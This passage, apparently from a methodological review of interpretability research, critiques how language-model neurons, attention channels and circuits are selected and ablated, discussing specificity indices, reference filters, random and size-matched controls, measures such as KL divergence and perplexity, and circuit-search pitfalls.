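The damage also grew with the number of neurons suppressed. Suppressing 0.1% of each layer, or about ten neurons per layer, left accuracy at 75.9% on MBPP+ and 82.9% on HumanEval+. At 0.5%, accuracy was 59.3% and 40.2%. This gradual decline makes it less likely that a single neuron is responsible for the collapse. But the sweep covers only the two coding benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether suppressing fewer neurons has effects more specific to code than suppressing more.

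The researchers also selected maths neurons in two larger models, again filtering against WikiText-2. In Llama-3.1-8B they suppressed 50 MLP neurons or 50 attention channels per layer, and in OLMo-3.1-32B they suppressed a fixed percentage.

| Benchmark | Llama, intact | Llama, MLP | Llama, attention | OLMo, intact | OLMo, 1% of MLP | OLMo, 5% of MLP | OLMo, 1% of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
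| MATH-500 | 50.4 | 8.8 | 27.0 | 86.4 | 56.8 | 6.7 | 85.6 |
| AMC | 24.6 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 79.9 | 14.2 | 7.5 | 76.9 |
| GPQA | 29.8 | 24.8 | 22.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 | 37.8 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | 72.9 | 69.9 | 67.4 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 77.8 | 82.6 |

In both models, suppressing the selected MLP neurons reduced maths performance far more than general knowledge performance. But the tests cover less than those for Qwen3-4B, because every benchmark outside maths (including ARC, a science test used only with Llama) is multiple choice. Neurons that help a model write any long, worked solution could therefore look specific to maths on these tests. In Qwen3-4B, where the researchers also tested coding, suppressing the maths-selected neurons lowered coding accuracy by 12 and 16 points but general knowledge accuracy by less than 4.

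### What the specificity index measures

To compare methods with a single number, Wang, Liu and colleagues define an intervention specificity index:

$$\text{ISI} = \max\left\{0,\ \ln\frac{\Delta_T}{\Delta_G + 0.01}\right\} .$$

Here $\Delta_T$ is the average relative drop in accuracy on the target benchmarks, and $\Delta_G$ is the average on the others. The relative drop is the accuracy lost divided by the original accuracy, with any gain counted as zero.

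For the code-selected MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The relative drops are 0.961 on MBPP+ and 0.985 on HumanEval+, so $\Delta_T$ is 0.973.
2. On the other benchmarks, they are 0.095 for MATH-500, 0.140 for AMC, and zero for MMLU-Redux and GPQA, both of which improved. This makes $\Delta_G$ 0.059.
3. The ratio is 0.973 / 0.069, or about 14.2, and its natural logarithm is 2.65.

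The two zeros greatly affect the index, which would be 2.03 on the maths benchmarks alone and 2.17 if the formula counted a gain as a side effect of the same size as a loss. The GPQA score rose by about 7 points, or 14 of its 198 questions, so it isn't clear that suppression left the model's other abilities unchanged.

GPQA also explains most of the gap between the local alignment score and a much simpler method, which ranks neurons by their average activation and ignores the direction of their writes. With the simpler method, the index was 2.22, and coding accuracy fell to 11.4% on MBPP+ and 12.2% on HumanEval+. Without GPQA, the index is 2.40 for the alignment score and 2.28 for average activation. Selecting neurons by alignment score still damaged coding more, but this experiment is weak evidence that the score selects more specific neurons. Its advantage over average activation was larger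 for maths-selected MLP neurons in the same model (1.76 against 0.75) and smaller in OLMo (1.65 against 1.47).

The index is a ratio, so it is also a poor measure of the size of an effect. Choosing the neurons that write most consistently against their layer's update gave an index of 1.04 on code, and the model lost 14 points on MBPP+ and none on HumanEval+. One of the gradient methods had a similar index, 1.07, but it reduced the MBPP+ score to zero and roughly halved accuracy on the two maths benchmarks.

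### Crossing the targets

If coding performance falls while other abilities barely change, the reason could be that code is fragile. One missing bracket makes a program fail, whereas a small slip in a written explanation may not matter. If fragility were the whole explanation, suppressing neurons selected for maths should also harm code more than maths.

Wang, Liu and colleagues checked this using perplexity. The table adds their unfiltered results, for which they suppressed five neurons per layer.

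| MLP neurons selected on | Filter | Change in perplexity on code | On maths | On WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | WikiText-2 | +77% | +24% | +2.8% |
| Maths | WikiText-2 | +25% | +129% | +2.6% |
| Code | None | +264% | +170% | +741% |
| Maths | None | +17% | +35% | +59% |

With the filter, each group harmed its own subject most. Fragility can't explain both rows, and the accuracies show the same reversal. This is the paper's best evidence that the selected MLP neurons are somewhat specific. The specificity is only relative, since each group also raised the other subject's perplexity by about a quarter.

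The attention channels show no such pattern. Suppressing the code-selected channels raised perplexity by 6.17% on code and 6.18% on maths. Suppressing the maths-selected channels raised it by 4.5% on code and 7.3% on maths.

### How much of the specificity comes from the filter

Going by the index, filtering made the selections less specific. The average drops below follow from the published accuracies for Qwen3-4B's MLP neurons.

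| Neurons selected on | Filter | Suppressed per layer | Average target drop | Average drop elsewhere | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | None | 5 | 54.8% | 2.0% | 2.91 |
| Code | WikiText-2 | About 97 | 97.3% | 5.9% | 2.65 |
| Maths | None | 5 | 49.6% | 1.7% | 2.93 |
| Maths | WikiText-2 | About 97 | 77.8% | 12.4% | 1.76 |

These comparisons aren't fair because the filtered runs suppressed about 19 times as many neurons, and suppressing more neurons usually also causes more damage outside the target. A fairer test would run both selections at the same sizes and compare their side effects when they cause equal harm to the target.

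The unfiltered code result is also less specific than its index suggests. Accuracy on MBPP+, the benchmark used to choose the neurons, fell only from 82.3% to 74.3%, while accuracy on HumanEval+ fell to zero. Both benchmarks consist of short Python problems, so total failure on just one looks more like a problem with answer format than a loss of coding ability. The index also covers only benchmark accuracy, so it leaves out the 741% rise in WikiText-2 perplexity.

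The filter still seems useful. Ten unfiltered neurons per layer were enough to degrade the model's writing severely, whereas about 97 filtered ones left it able to answer most maths and general knowledge questions. The filter seems to remove a small number of neurons with very large general effects, some of which may support extreme activations.

The small change on WikiText-2 is weaker support than it appears, because the same corpus supplied both the exclusion list and the test. A fairer check would filter against WikiText-2 and measure perplexity on different general text. However, the method does not depend on WikiText-2 as the reference. When Wang, Liu and colleagues repeated the code selection with FineWeb, a large sample of web text, as the reference, no benchmark's accuracy changed by more than about 3 points, and both coding benchmarks stayed below 4%.

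However, prose may be the wrong kind of reference. The target scores come from answers the model generated, while the WikiText-2 scores come from text it was given. A neuron that helps answer questions on any subject could have a high target score and a low WikiText-2 score, and so pass the filter. This might explain why the code-selected neurons also affected maths. Using the model's answers to maths problems as the reference for code would test this explanation.

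*RACE* includes no run with randomly chosen neurons, though some of its rival rankings partly make up for this. When MLP neurons were chosen by the ratio of their average alignment to its variation, for example, suppressing 1% of each layer left both coding benchmarks slightly above their original accuracies, so suppressing that many neurons doesn't always cause a collapse. But that ranking may favour neurons with steady alignment and very small outputs, and a random sample would include more active ones.

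### Python comprehensions

A narrower experiment targeted Python comprehensions, which are compact expressions that build one collection from another, such as `[num ** 2 for num in nums]`. They are a stylistic choice, since a programmer can always write a loop instead. Wang, Liu and colleagues scored neurons on 1,000 statements containing comprehensions, filtered against WikiText-2, and suppressed ten neurons per layer in Qwen3-4B.

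The number of answers with a comprehension fell from 55 to 16 on MBPP+ and from 36 to 14 on HumanEval+. Suppressing ten neurons per layer chosen on code in general left 44 and 33, respectively. This comparison holds the number of neurons fixed and suggests that a narrow scoring set can find neurons with a narrower effect.

The researchers conclude that the intervention largely preserved working code, but they measured correctness only on answers that still contained a comprehension. On MBPP+, 14 of the 16 remaining answers were correct, compared with 51 of the original 55. Checking the answers that lost the comprehension would show whether the model had switched to loops or started writing broken code.

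The sample outputs suggest that at least some of the code broke. In one, the model wrote `[num**2]` where it had previously written `[num ** 2 for num in nums]`. Another contains `[string for len(string) == size]`, which isn't valid Python. In both cases the model seems to have left out part of a comprehension. Five examples are too few to establish how common this was, but the accuracy on all 378 MBPP+ problems would show it.

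### Filtering by score and filtering by effect

A neuron can score high on code and low on reference data, but these scores don't show whether the model needs the neuron for either one.

Suppose an experimenter could remove each of the eight neurons separately and measure the losses in accuracy, and that these losses simply add up:

| Neuron | Selected by the filter | Loss on code | Loss on text |
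|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 30 | 30 |
| B | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| C | No | 15 | 1 |
| D | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| E | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| F | No | 0 | 5 |
| G | No | 5 | 0 |
| H | No | 0 | 0 |

Removing B, D and E lowers performance by 30 points on code and 20 on text. The filter kept E because E writes little on ordinary text, even though the model relies on that output. It rejected C, which is active on text but not needed there. Removing B, C and G instead would lower performance by the same 30 points on code but by only 1 on text.

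Neuron A is a different kind of omission, because the model depends on it for code as much as for everything else. Excluding it is right when the goal is to find neurons specific to code, but wrong when the goal is to find everything that writing code requires.

The attention results may be a real example of this. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the top 1% of each layer on code, maths and WikiText-2. Of the attention channels that appeared in any of the three lists, 26.4% appeared in all of them, compared with 8.5% of MLP neurons. Suppressing five unfiltered attention channels per layer, chosen on code, reduced the HumanEval+ score from 83.5% to 45.7%. After filtering, suppressing about 26 per layer reduced it only to 80.5%, so the exclusion list evidently contained channels needed for coding.

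In OLMo, suppressing 1% of the filtered attention channels gave an index of zero for every method. Suppressing the channels chosen by alignment lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by less than a point, so there was hardly any effect that could be specific. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that attention channels are broadly shared and that the filter removes most of the useful ones. But the explanation, whatever it is, doesn't apply equally to all models. In Llama, suppressing 50 filtered attention channels per layer nearly halved accuracy on MATH-500 and lowered the MMLU-Redux score by less than 6 points.

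Filtering by measured effect would avoid some of these errors, but it takes a lot of computation. Qwen3-4B has about 350,000 MLP neurons, and testing each one separately would require that many ablations on both datasets. Gradients can estimate all the effects together, but Wang, Liu and colleagues put the computation required at about 144 times that of running the model normally. Their own score added 63% to the computation of a normal run.

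Ranking channels by their estimated effects does not guarantee that the filter will work either. The researchers applied the same filter to two gradient-based rankings, and suppressing the selected attention channels still severely damaged the model's performance. With one method, suppressing the channels selected for code reduced scores to zero on MBPP+, 2.6% on MATH-500 and 6.1% on MMLU-Redux. Each gradient estimates the effect of a small change to one channel, whereas the experiment switched off a whole group. An exclusion list of fixed length can also miss channels that are harmful to suppress but rank just below its cutoff.

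### Using a changed prompt as the reference

A researcher can compare two nearly identical prompts that require different answers, instead of comparing code with general text. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For instance, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is".

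They scored each MLP neuron by

$$\big(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} ,$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. The product estimates how much replacing the activation would change that preference. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, however important it is for producing language. The subtraction therefore does much of the work of a reference set, and it does so within the task itself.

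Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and tested their effect on every other task. They replaced the neurons' activations with those from the other task's alternative prompt, because setting them to zero could cause damage unrelated to the neurons' function. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in different domains.

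| Neurons selected on | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This crossed test is much broader than a comparison of code with maths. It also never tests a group of neurons on the task used to select that group. The social reasoning result is the weakest, because a loss of 7.9 points is small even within that domain.

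Tasks within a domain can also share more than a type of reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt layout, with two solved examples followed by a question, and the nine arithmetic tasks are closely related. These similarities could explain some of the overlap within domains, but Han and colleagues report that similarity in meaning doesn't account for all of it. They also found that GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, separates language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

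However, the method can miss neurons that the model needs for all addition. If such a neuron responds identically to "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", it gets a score of zero, and replacing its activation with the one from the alternative prompt would change nothing. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results, so the replacement value alone doesn't explain the specificity. But those ablations tested only neurons that the prompt comparison had selected.

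### Selecting by contrast with control text

Neuroscientists locate language areas in the brain by finding regions that respond more to sentences than to meaningless strings. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) applied the same contrast to language models. It compared activations on 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and selected the units with the most reliable difference. Each unit is one entry of the residual stream after a layer, so ablating it removes what that layer and all earlier ones have written to that entry.

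Removing the top 1% of units left the models unable to continue familiar text. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally continues with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, it repeated the word "fool". Removing the same number of random units left its answer intact. Across ten models and three sets of language tests, removing 0.125% of units had a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), compared with 0.1 for random units.

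The experiment is good evidence that the selected units matter more than typical ones, but it doesn't show that they serve only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that removing the units leaves a model unable to understand its input, and therefore unable to do any task posed in words. Non-words are a suitable reference for excluding units that respond to any string of characters, but not for excluding units that every verbal task needs. The random control is also limited, because a small random sample could easily miss the few entries of the stream with extreme activations.

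This looks very different from the result of Han and colleagues, who found that removing language neurons barely affected other domains. The two experiments remove different components, but the reference set probably also matters a lot. Comparing "key" with "keys" finds neurons that handle a grammatical distinction, while comparing sentences with non-words finds whatever the model uses to process sentences.

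AlKhamissi and colleagues had mixed results for other abilities. To find reasoning units, they contrasted hard with easy arithmetic, and the expected specialisation appeared in only three models. To find units for reasoning about other people's minds, they contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and the expected specialisation appeared in only four models.

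*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, had more discouraging results. It used the same two contrasts in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Each test removed 1% of units, which were either the most responsive, the least responsive or one of 15 random samples. Removing the most responsive units was not significantly worse than removing the least responsive or random units on any benchmark. On a maths benchmark, removing the least responsive units did significantly more damage than removing the most responsive ones.

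In a cross-task test on three benchmarks about other people's beliefs, they also found that removing units chosen with the arithmetic contrast lowered accuracy more than removing units chosen with the belief contrast on every benchmark. The selection procedure therefore failed to make the intended distinction. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that small and narrow stimulus sets may be partly to blame, since each belief contrast used only ten stories of each kind. Their study did not retest the contrast between sentences and non-words, so the original result on language still stands.

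### Neurons for particular languages

Researchers who look for neurons specific to French or Chinese compare several languages at once, so each language serves as a reference for the others. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced a widely used score for this, called language activation probability entropy. If $p_k$ is the fraction of tokens in language $k$ on which a neuron's activation is positive, the score is

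$$-\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k , \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m} .$$

A neuron that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in seven languages scores $\ln 7$, or 1.95. The method selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, after excluding those that are rarely active in any language. Setting one language's neurons to zero raised perplexity in that language and had little effect on others. Because the test measures how each language's neurons affect the other languages too, it gives stronger evidence of specificity than a loss in one language would.

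However, a neuron can score low even if it is active in more than one language. A neuron that is equally active in Indonesian and Malay and inactive in five other languages scores 0.69. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that the method counts such neurons as specific to each of their languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found strong overlap between the neurons for Indonesian and Malay, and some between those for Chinese and Japanese, which share written characters.

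The selection also depends on the researcher's cutoffs, as *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns after applying the score to programming languages. Like local alignment, the score measures activity but not whether the output depends on it.

*CRANE* (2026) instead selects neurons by their estimated relevance to the output. It then suppresses the same number of neurons for each language and tests whether performance drops more in the target language than in the others. It calls the resulting neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive", a weaker claim than that they belong to one language.

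Requiring neurons to be exclusive to one language may be a mistake if the aim is to find the neurons a model needs for that language. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) separates neurons specific to one language from those that several languages share. Deactivating both groups harmed the target language more than deactivating the specific neurons alone, so a filter that removed every shared neuron would miss some of the neurons the model uses for that language.

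## Controls and measures for an ablation result

If accuracy falls after an ablation of a hundred selected neurons, the model may have lost something it needs that those neurons compute. But removing any hundred neurons might have had the same effect, or the selected neurons might be at a depth where the model is especially sensitive to ablation. A control is a comparison in which we would still expect accuracy to fall if one of these rival explanations were true, but not if the first explanation were.

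| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Equal number of random components | Losing that many components does harm whichever they are |
| Changes of equal size in the same place | The model reacts to the size of the disturbance |
| Components from the same layers | Some depths are fragile |
| Components whose removal does equal harm | General damage produces the result |
| Components with equally large scores of the opposite sign | Only the size of the score matters |
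| Data that played no part in the selection | The selection fits accidents of one dataset |
| New random draws or training seeds | One run was lucky |

### Random and matched components

Random components are a weak baseline because most parts of a model do little for any one task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared discovered circuits with random sets of connections in four language models. At the size where the discovered circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, it beat the random circuit by 86 to 94 percentage points, so the random circuits preserved essentially nothing. Repeating the search with three different discovery sets gave circuits that shared at least 80% of their combined connections. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of discovery set, but a circuit that also serves many other tasks could be just as stable.

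Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared growing sets of attention heads with randomly chosen ones. Their prompts describe everyday situations, such as a painting that is north of someone who then turns around. To classify a head, they replaced its activation with its activation on a changed prompt and measured the effect on the answer. Abstraction-sensitive heads have the most effect when "North" becomes "South", which should change the answer, and content-sensitive heads when the painting becomes a mountain, which shouldn't.

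The researchers then zeroed the top $k$ heads of each kind, for increasing $k$, and measured how well the model's answers still tracked human accuracy. For each $k$, they also zeroed five random sets of other heads. In Gemma-4-12B, zeroing content-sensitive heads weakened the match with humans even at small $k$, while zeroing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than zeroing random heads did. The combined results from 15 models showed a similar difference between the two kinds.

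Varying $k$ guards against reporting only the set size that looks best. But the content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers than the abstraction-sensitive ones, and zeroing an early head can disturb every layer after it. Depth could therefore explain at least part of the result. Random heads from the same layers would be a better control.

Five random sets are also few. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula that makes the problem clear. If $B$ control runs produce effects $T_1, \dots, T_B$ and the real run produces $T_{\text{obs}}$, then

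$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1} .$$

With five random sets, $p$ can't go below 1/6, even if ablating the selected set does more harm than ablating any of them. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 random sets. Studdiford and Lupyan combined all set sizes $k$ in one regression, which uses more of the data, but the top 20 heads include the top 10, so the results at different sizes aren't independent.

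*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses randomised networks as controls, which keep the architecture but disrupt what the network learned. Running the whole interpretability method on such a network shows what results it gives without the learned structure. Local alignment needs this check because the neurons of an untrained layer also have a positive average score.

Matching on damage is harder because the experimenter must first measure many candidate sets, as Gong and colleagues did with random trios of heads. As a sign control, Wang, Liu and colleagues used the neurons that write most consistently against their layer's update. These neurons' scores may not match the aligned neurons' scores in size, because a layer's scores add up to a positive number and its negative scores are probably smaller.

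Held-out data is the easiest control in the table to apply. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds each circuit on 1,000 prompts and measures ablation accuracy on 200 others. With 200 prompts, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so small differences between circuits would still be hard to interpret.

### Disturbances of equal size

Suppressing the top 1% of neurons by local alignment score usually changes the residual stream more than suppressing a random 1%, because high-scoring neurons contribute large shares of their layer's update. Any extra harm to the output could therefore come from the size of the change rather than from the neurons' alignment.

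Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, removed this explanation by constructing noise of exactly the right size. MambaVision is an image classifier that mixes attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence through a running state. Their control works as follows:

1. Replacing a block's output $\mathbf{x}$ with its mean $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ adds $\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \bar{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}$ to the residual stream.
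2. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. If $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ is (−2, 0, 1), the control might add (0, 1, −2).
3. The two changes have the same length and enter at the same place, but the shuffled one no longer points where the block's output pointed.
4. Accuracy under the control minus accuracy under the real ablation gives the content effect. A positive value means that removing the block's actual output did more harm than noise.

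The test used 50,000 images, with ten shuffles per block. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing one of the 12 blocks lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points. The noise largely reproduced this pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two sets of losses. For the block that seemed most important, accuracy fell by 1.13 points under the real ablation and 1.29 under the noise. Only one block had a significant content effect after correction for multiple tests, of 0.19 points.

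A non-significant difference doesn't show that two effects are equal, because a noisy experiment would also produce one. Kousar and Zia therefore fixed a margin of 0.10 points before the ten-shuffle runs and checked whether the 90% interval for the average content effect lay inside it. The interval ran from −0.044 to +0.016, which is within the margin.

They also needed to show that the test can detect content effects when there are any. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer with only attention blocks and MLPs, seven of 12 layers had significant effects. In five of those seven, the real ablation did more harm than the noise, by up to 4.2 points. In Swin-T, another attention-only model, eight of 12 blocks had significant effects.

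However, ablating a MambaVision block does so little damage that a large content effect is hardly possible. When Kousar and Zia divided the typical content effect by the typical damage, they got 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. So MambaVision is unusual mainly in how little it depends on any single block.

Removing whole groups of blocks gave different results. Because changes from different blocks can reinforce one another in the residual stream, the noise in this comparison used the same shuffle for every block in a stage. The figures are losses of accuracy in percentage points.

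| Blocks | Sum of single losses | Loss when removed together | Loss from matched noise in all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 1.1 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Six attention blocks | 3.0 | 20.6 | 7.8 |

The harm from losing a whole group clearly remains after applying the control, but most of the apparent interaction between pairs disappears. Matched noise reproduced nearly all of the extra loss in three of the four pairs of attention blocks with the strongest interactions. A researcher who had compared the pairs only with independently shuffled noise would have attributed all four interactions to what the blocks compute.

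Averaging over ten shuffles also reduced the estimated content effect for the first block of Swin-T, from 1.65 points with a single shuffle to 0.32.

Kousar and Zia limit their claims to MambaVision, and DeiT-Small, whose design is closer to a language model's, had by far the largest content share. Their results therefore don't justify inferring that ablation in language models mostly measures fragile positions. The control should also work in language models, since it only requires changing a residual stream. For one MLP neuron, the experimenter would add a shuffled copy of $-a_j\mathbf{w}_j$ instead of the original vector.

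Shuffling could be a problem in language models with massive activations, because it can put a large change into an entry that is normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled noise lowered performance by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia's second control flips the signs of random entries instead, so each entry keeps its size. This control is weaker because about half the entries don't change, but in MambaVision it led to the same conclusions.

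### Alignment compared with its background

Alignment scores also need controls before any ablation. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) measured how closely an attention head's output points along the head's own value vector at the same position, which is the content the head could pass on from that token. As a control, they used the value vector from a random earlier position in the same text. This control is needed because, if a head's values all point in roughly the same direction, its output will align with any of them.

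Across nine models with 5,408 heads, this background accounted for 48% to 63% of the alignment. In Pythia 6.9B, the average cosine similarity was 0.340 with the token's own value and 0.198 with an earlier one. The remaining alignment is real, but reporting 0.340 alone would greatly overstate how much is specific to the token's own value.

They also used three frozen models to test whether the score predicts an effect. For one head at a time, they removed the part of its output along its own value and measured the change in prediction loss. They repeated the measurement on a second set of documents to see how far the results agreed.

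| Model | Agreement between the two sets of measured effects | Correlation of effect with alignment | Correlation of effect with alignment above background |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.53 | −0.03 | 0.25 |

The alignment scores agreed almost perfectly, at over 0.99, but the measured effects are noisy enough to hide a stronger relationship. This makes the weak correlations in the Pythia models hard to interpret. The correlation for Pythia-160M was 0.49 in an earlier run and 0.19 in this one, after several changes to the procedure.

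In their last experiment, Basavaraj and Kumar made the edit part of training. They trained language models of about 51 million parameters from scratch, and each model learned how much of the own-value direction to remove from each head. In the control models, the edit acted along a fixed arbitrary direction instead. They ran eight matched comparisons, one per random seed. Removing the own-value direction lowered validation loss by 0.0029 ($p = 0.002$), while the arbitrary edit changed it by +0.0011 ($p = 0.20$). The difference between the two edits was 0.0040 ($p = 0.002$).

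The benefit is tiny but consistent, and not every edit along a single direction would produce it. These models learned to work without the removed part of their heads' outputs, so the result doesn't mean that a model trained with that part could lose it without harm. The control also differs from the real edit in more than direction. An own-value direction changes with every token, whereas the arbitrary one stayed fixed, and the researchers did not match how much the two edits remove. Using an earlier token's value vector as the control direction would fix the first problem and probably reduce the second.

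### What each measure can hide

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.80, a chosen wrong token 0.10, and all other tokens, grouped as a single token, 0.10. The table compares different measures after four possible ablations. Loss is for the right token, and KL divergence is measured from the intact model's prediction.

| Prediction (right, chosen wrong, third) | Top answer | Logit difference | Loss | KL divergence |
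|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact: 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | Right | 2.08 | 0.22 | 0 |
| First ablation: 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | Right | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Second ablation: 0.48, 0.06, 0.46 | Right | 2.08 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Third ablation: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | Right | 4.58 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Fourth ablation: 0.39, 0.41, 0.20 | Wrong | −0.05 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

Accuracy stays at 100% for the first three ablations, then drops to 0% for the fourth, even though the fourth is hardly different from the first. Logit difference doesn't change under the second ablation because the right and wrong tokens lost the same proportion of their probability. KL divergence is above zero for all four, but it doesn't show whether the prediction got better or worse, so the third ablation, which improved the prediction, looks nearly as harmful as the others.

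The measures disagree in practice as well. In the smallest MambaVision model, Kousar and Zia froze the input-dependent parts of the computation in all six Mamba blocks. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points, but the average log-probability of the right class rose because the model had become more confident, including on images it got wrong. Kousar and Zia recommend also reporting the right class's rank, because a uniform change in confidence doesn't change the ranking.

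Perplexity on a fixed text can also be a poor guide to a model's success at generating text. Perplexity scores each token given the correct preceding text, but when a model generates a program, each token follows the model's own earlier output, including any mistakes. If the chance of a fatal error rises from 0.1% to 1% per token, the chance of completing 200 tokens without one falls from 82% to 13%, yet perplexity may barely change because it averages over tokens.

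### Floors and coherence

A score can't show much damage if it starts near the level of guessing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.8% on GPQA before Wang, Liu and colleagues suppressed its maths neurons, and 24.8% afterwards. Guessing among GPQA's four options gives 25%, so the model lost its entire margin over guessing. The small drop is therefore poor evidence that its scientific knowledge survived.

Random circuits can score above the expected zero for faithfulness. In *Query Circuits* (2025), they scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks, so a circuit that scores 0.2 there may have recovered nothing.

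At the floor, accuracy also can't distinguish the loss of one ability from general collapse. A coherence check looks for the difference, for instance by confirming that the model still gives valid answers, as Tiwari and colleagues did with "True" and "False". Kousar and Zia built such a check into a copying test for a small Mamba language model. They gave it 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 again. Nothing in the text predicts the first copy, so a higher loss there signals general damage. The second copy is predictable only by looking back at the first. They then froze different parts of the computation at average values:

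| What they froze | Copying accuracy | Loss on first copy | Loss on second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.1% | 12.75 | 6.94 |
| The part called $B$ | 0% | 12.81 | 12.42 |
| All three input-dependent parts | 0% | 15.11 | 14.37 |

Freezing $B$ and freezing all three parts both reduce copying to zero. Freezing $B$ barely affects the first copy, so it removes copying fairly selectively, while freezing all three parts makes the model worse at everything in the test.

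### Searching over ablations

Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 sets of components that have no real effect, and each measured loss has a standard error of 3.5 points. The largest apparent loss will typically be about 11 points, and most of it should disappear when the researcher tests that set on new prompts. Wang, Liu and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their ranking doesn't use ablation results, although they still have to choose how many neurons to suppress.

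A second problem arises when the search looks for a small circuit that works by itself. The search can find a circuit that matches the full model's output only because the effects of the removed components cancel out. If 20 components each add a random amount between −1 and 1 to a logit difference, there are about a million subsets, and thousands of them will usually reproduce the full model's total to within 0.01. Matching many prompts at once is harder, but a search over thousands of components has far more subsets to choose from. Testing on new prompts won't reveal the problem if the removed effects cancel in the same way on every prompt of the task.

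The size of a circuit depends partly on which edits the search can make, and a small circuit isn't necessarily close to the model's mechanism. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights at zero. Its pruning method reduces each model to the few nodes needed for a simple task and holds the other nodes at their average activations. A replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's real computation. The replication also reported that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss.

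Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set a stricter requirement. The remaining components must reproduce the output when any combination of the unimportant ones is removed, not only when all of them are removed together. They illustrate the difference with two components that cancel. Suppose A adds 4 to the logit difference, B adds 6 and C subtracts 6. Removing B and C together leaves the total at 4, so both would count as unimportant under the looser test. But removing only B gives −2 and removing only C gives 10, so both are important on that input under the stricter requirement.

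They justify the rule with an extreme case. Someone could invent a separate component for each training example that produces the right output for it, and declare all the other components unimportant on that example. These components would pass the looser test perfectly without describing anything in the model, but they would fail the stricter test because they interfere with one another whenever more than one is present.

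Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a four-layer language model into 38,912 simple pieces, of which about 205 are important at a typical token. Testing the removal of every subset of the unimportant pieces is impossible, so they sampled. During training they partly or fully removed these pieces, sometimes at random and sometimes in the combination that an optimiser found most damaging. The loss on new text was 2.71 for the original model, 2.84 with random removals, and 2.94 with only the important pieces left.

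The result falls well short of complete robustness. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because such a search can exploit random noise in parts of the model that the input hardly uses. How much robustness is enough remains an open question, but they suggest judging it by the ablations that researchers expect to perform.

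Averaging over prompts can hide cases where a circuit fails to match the full model. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the prompts on which published circuits differ most from the full model. On these prompts, the IOI circuit and the circuit for completing Python documentation both failed to match the model's behaviour.

### Statistical tests for circuits

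Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned several of these concerns into formal tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

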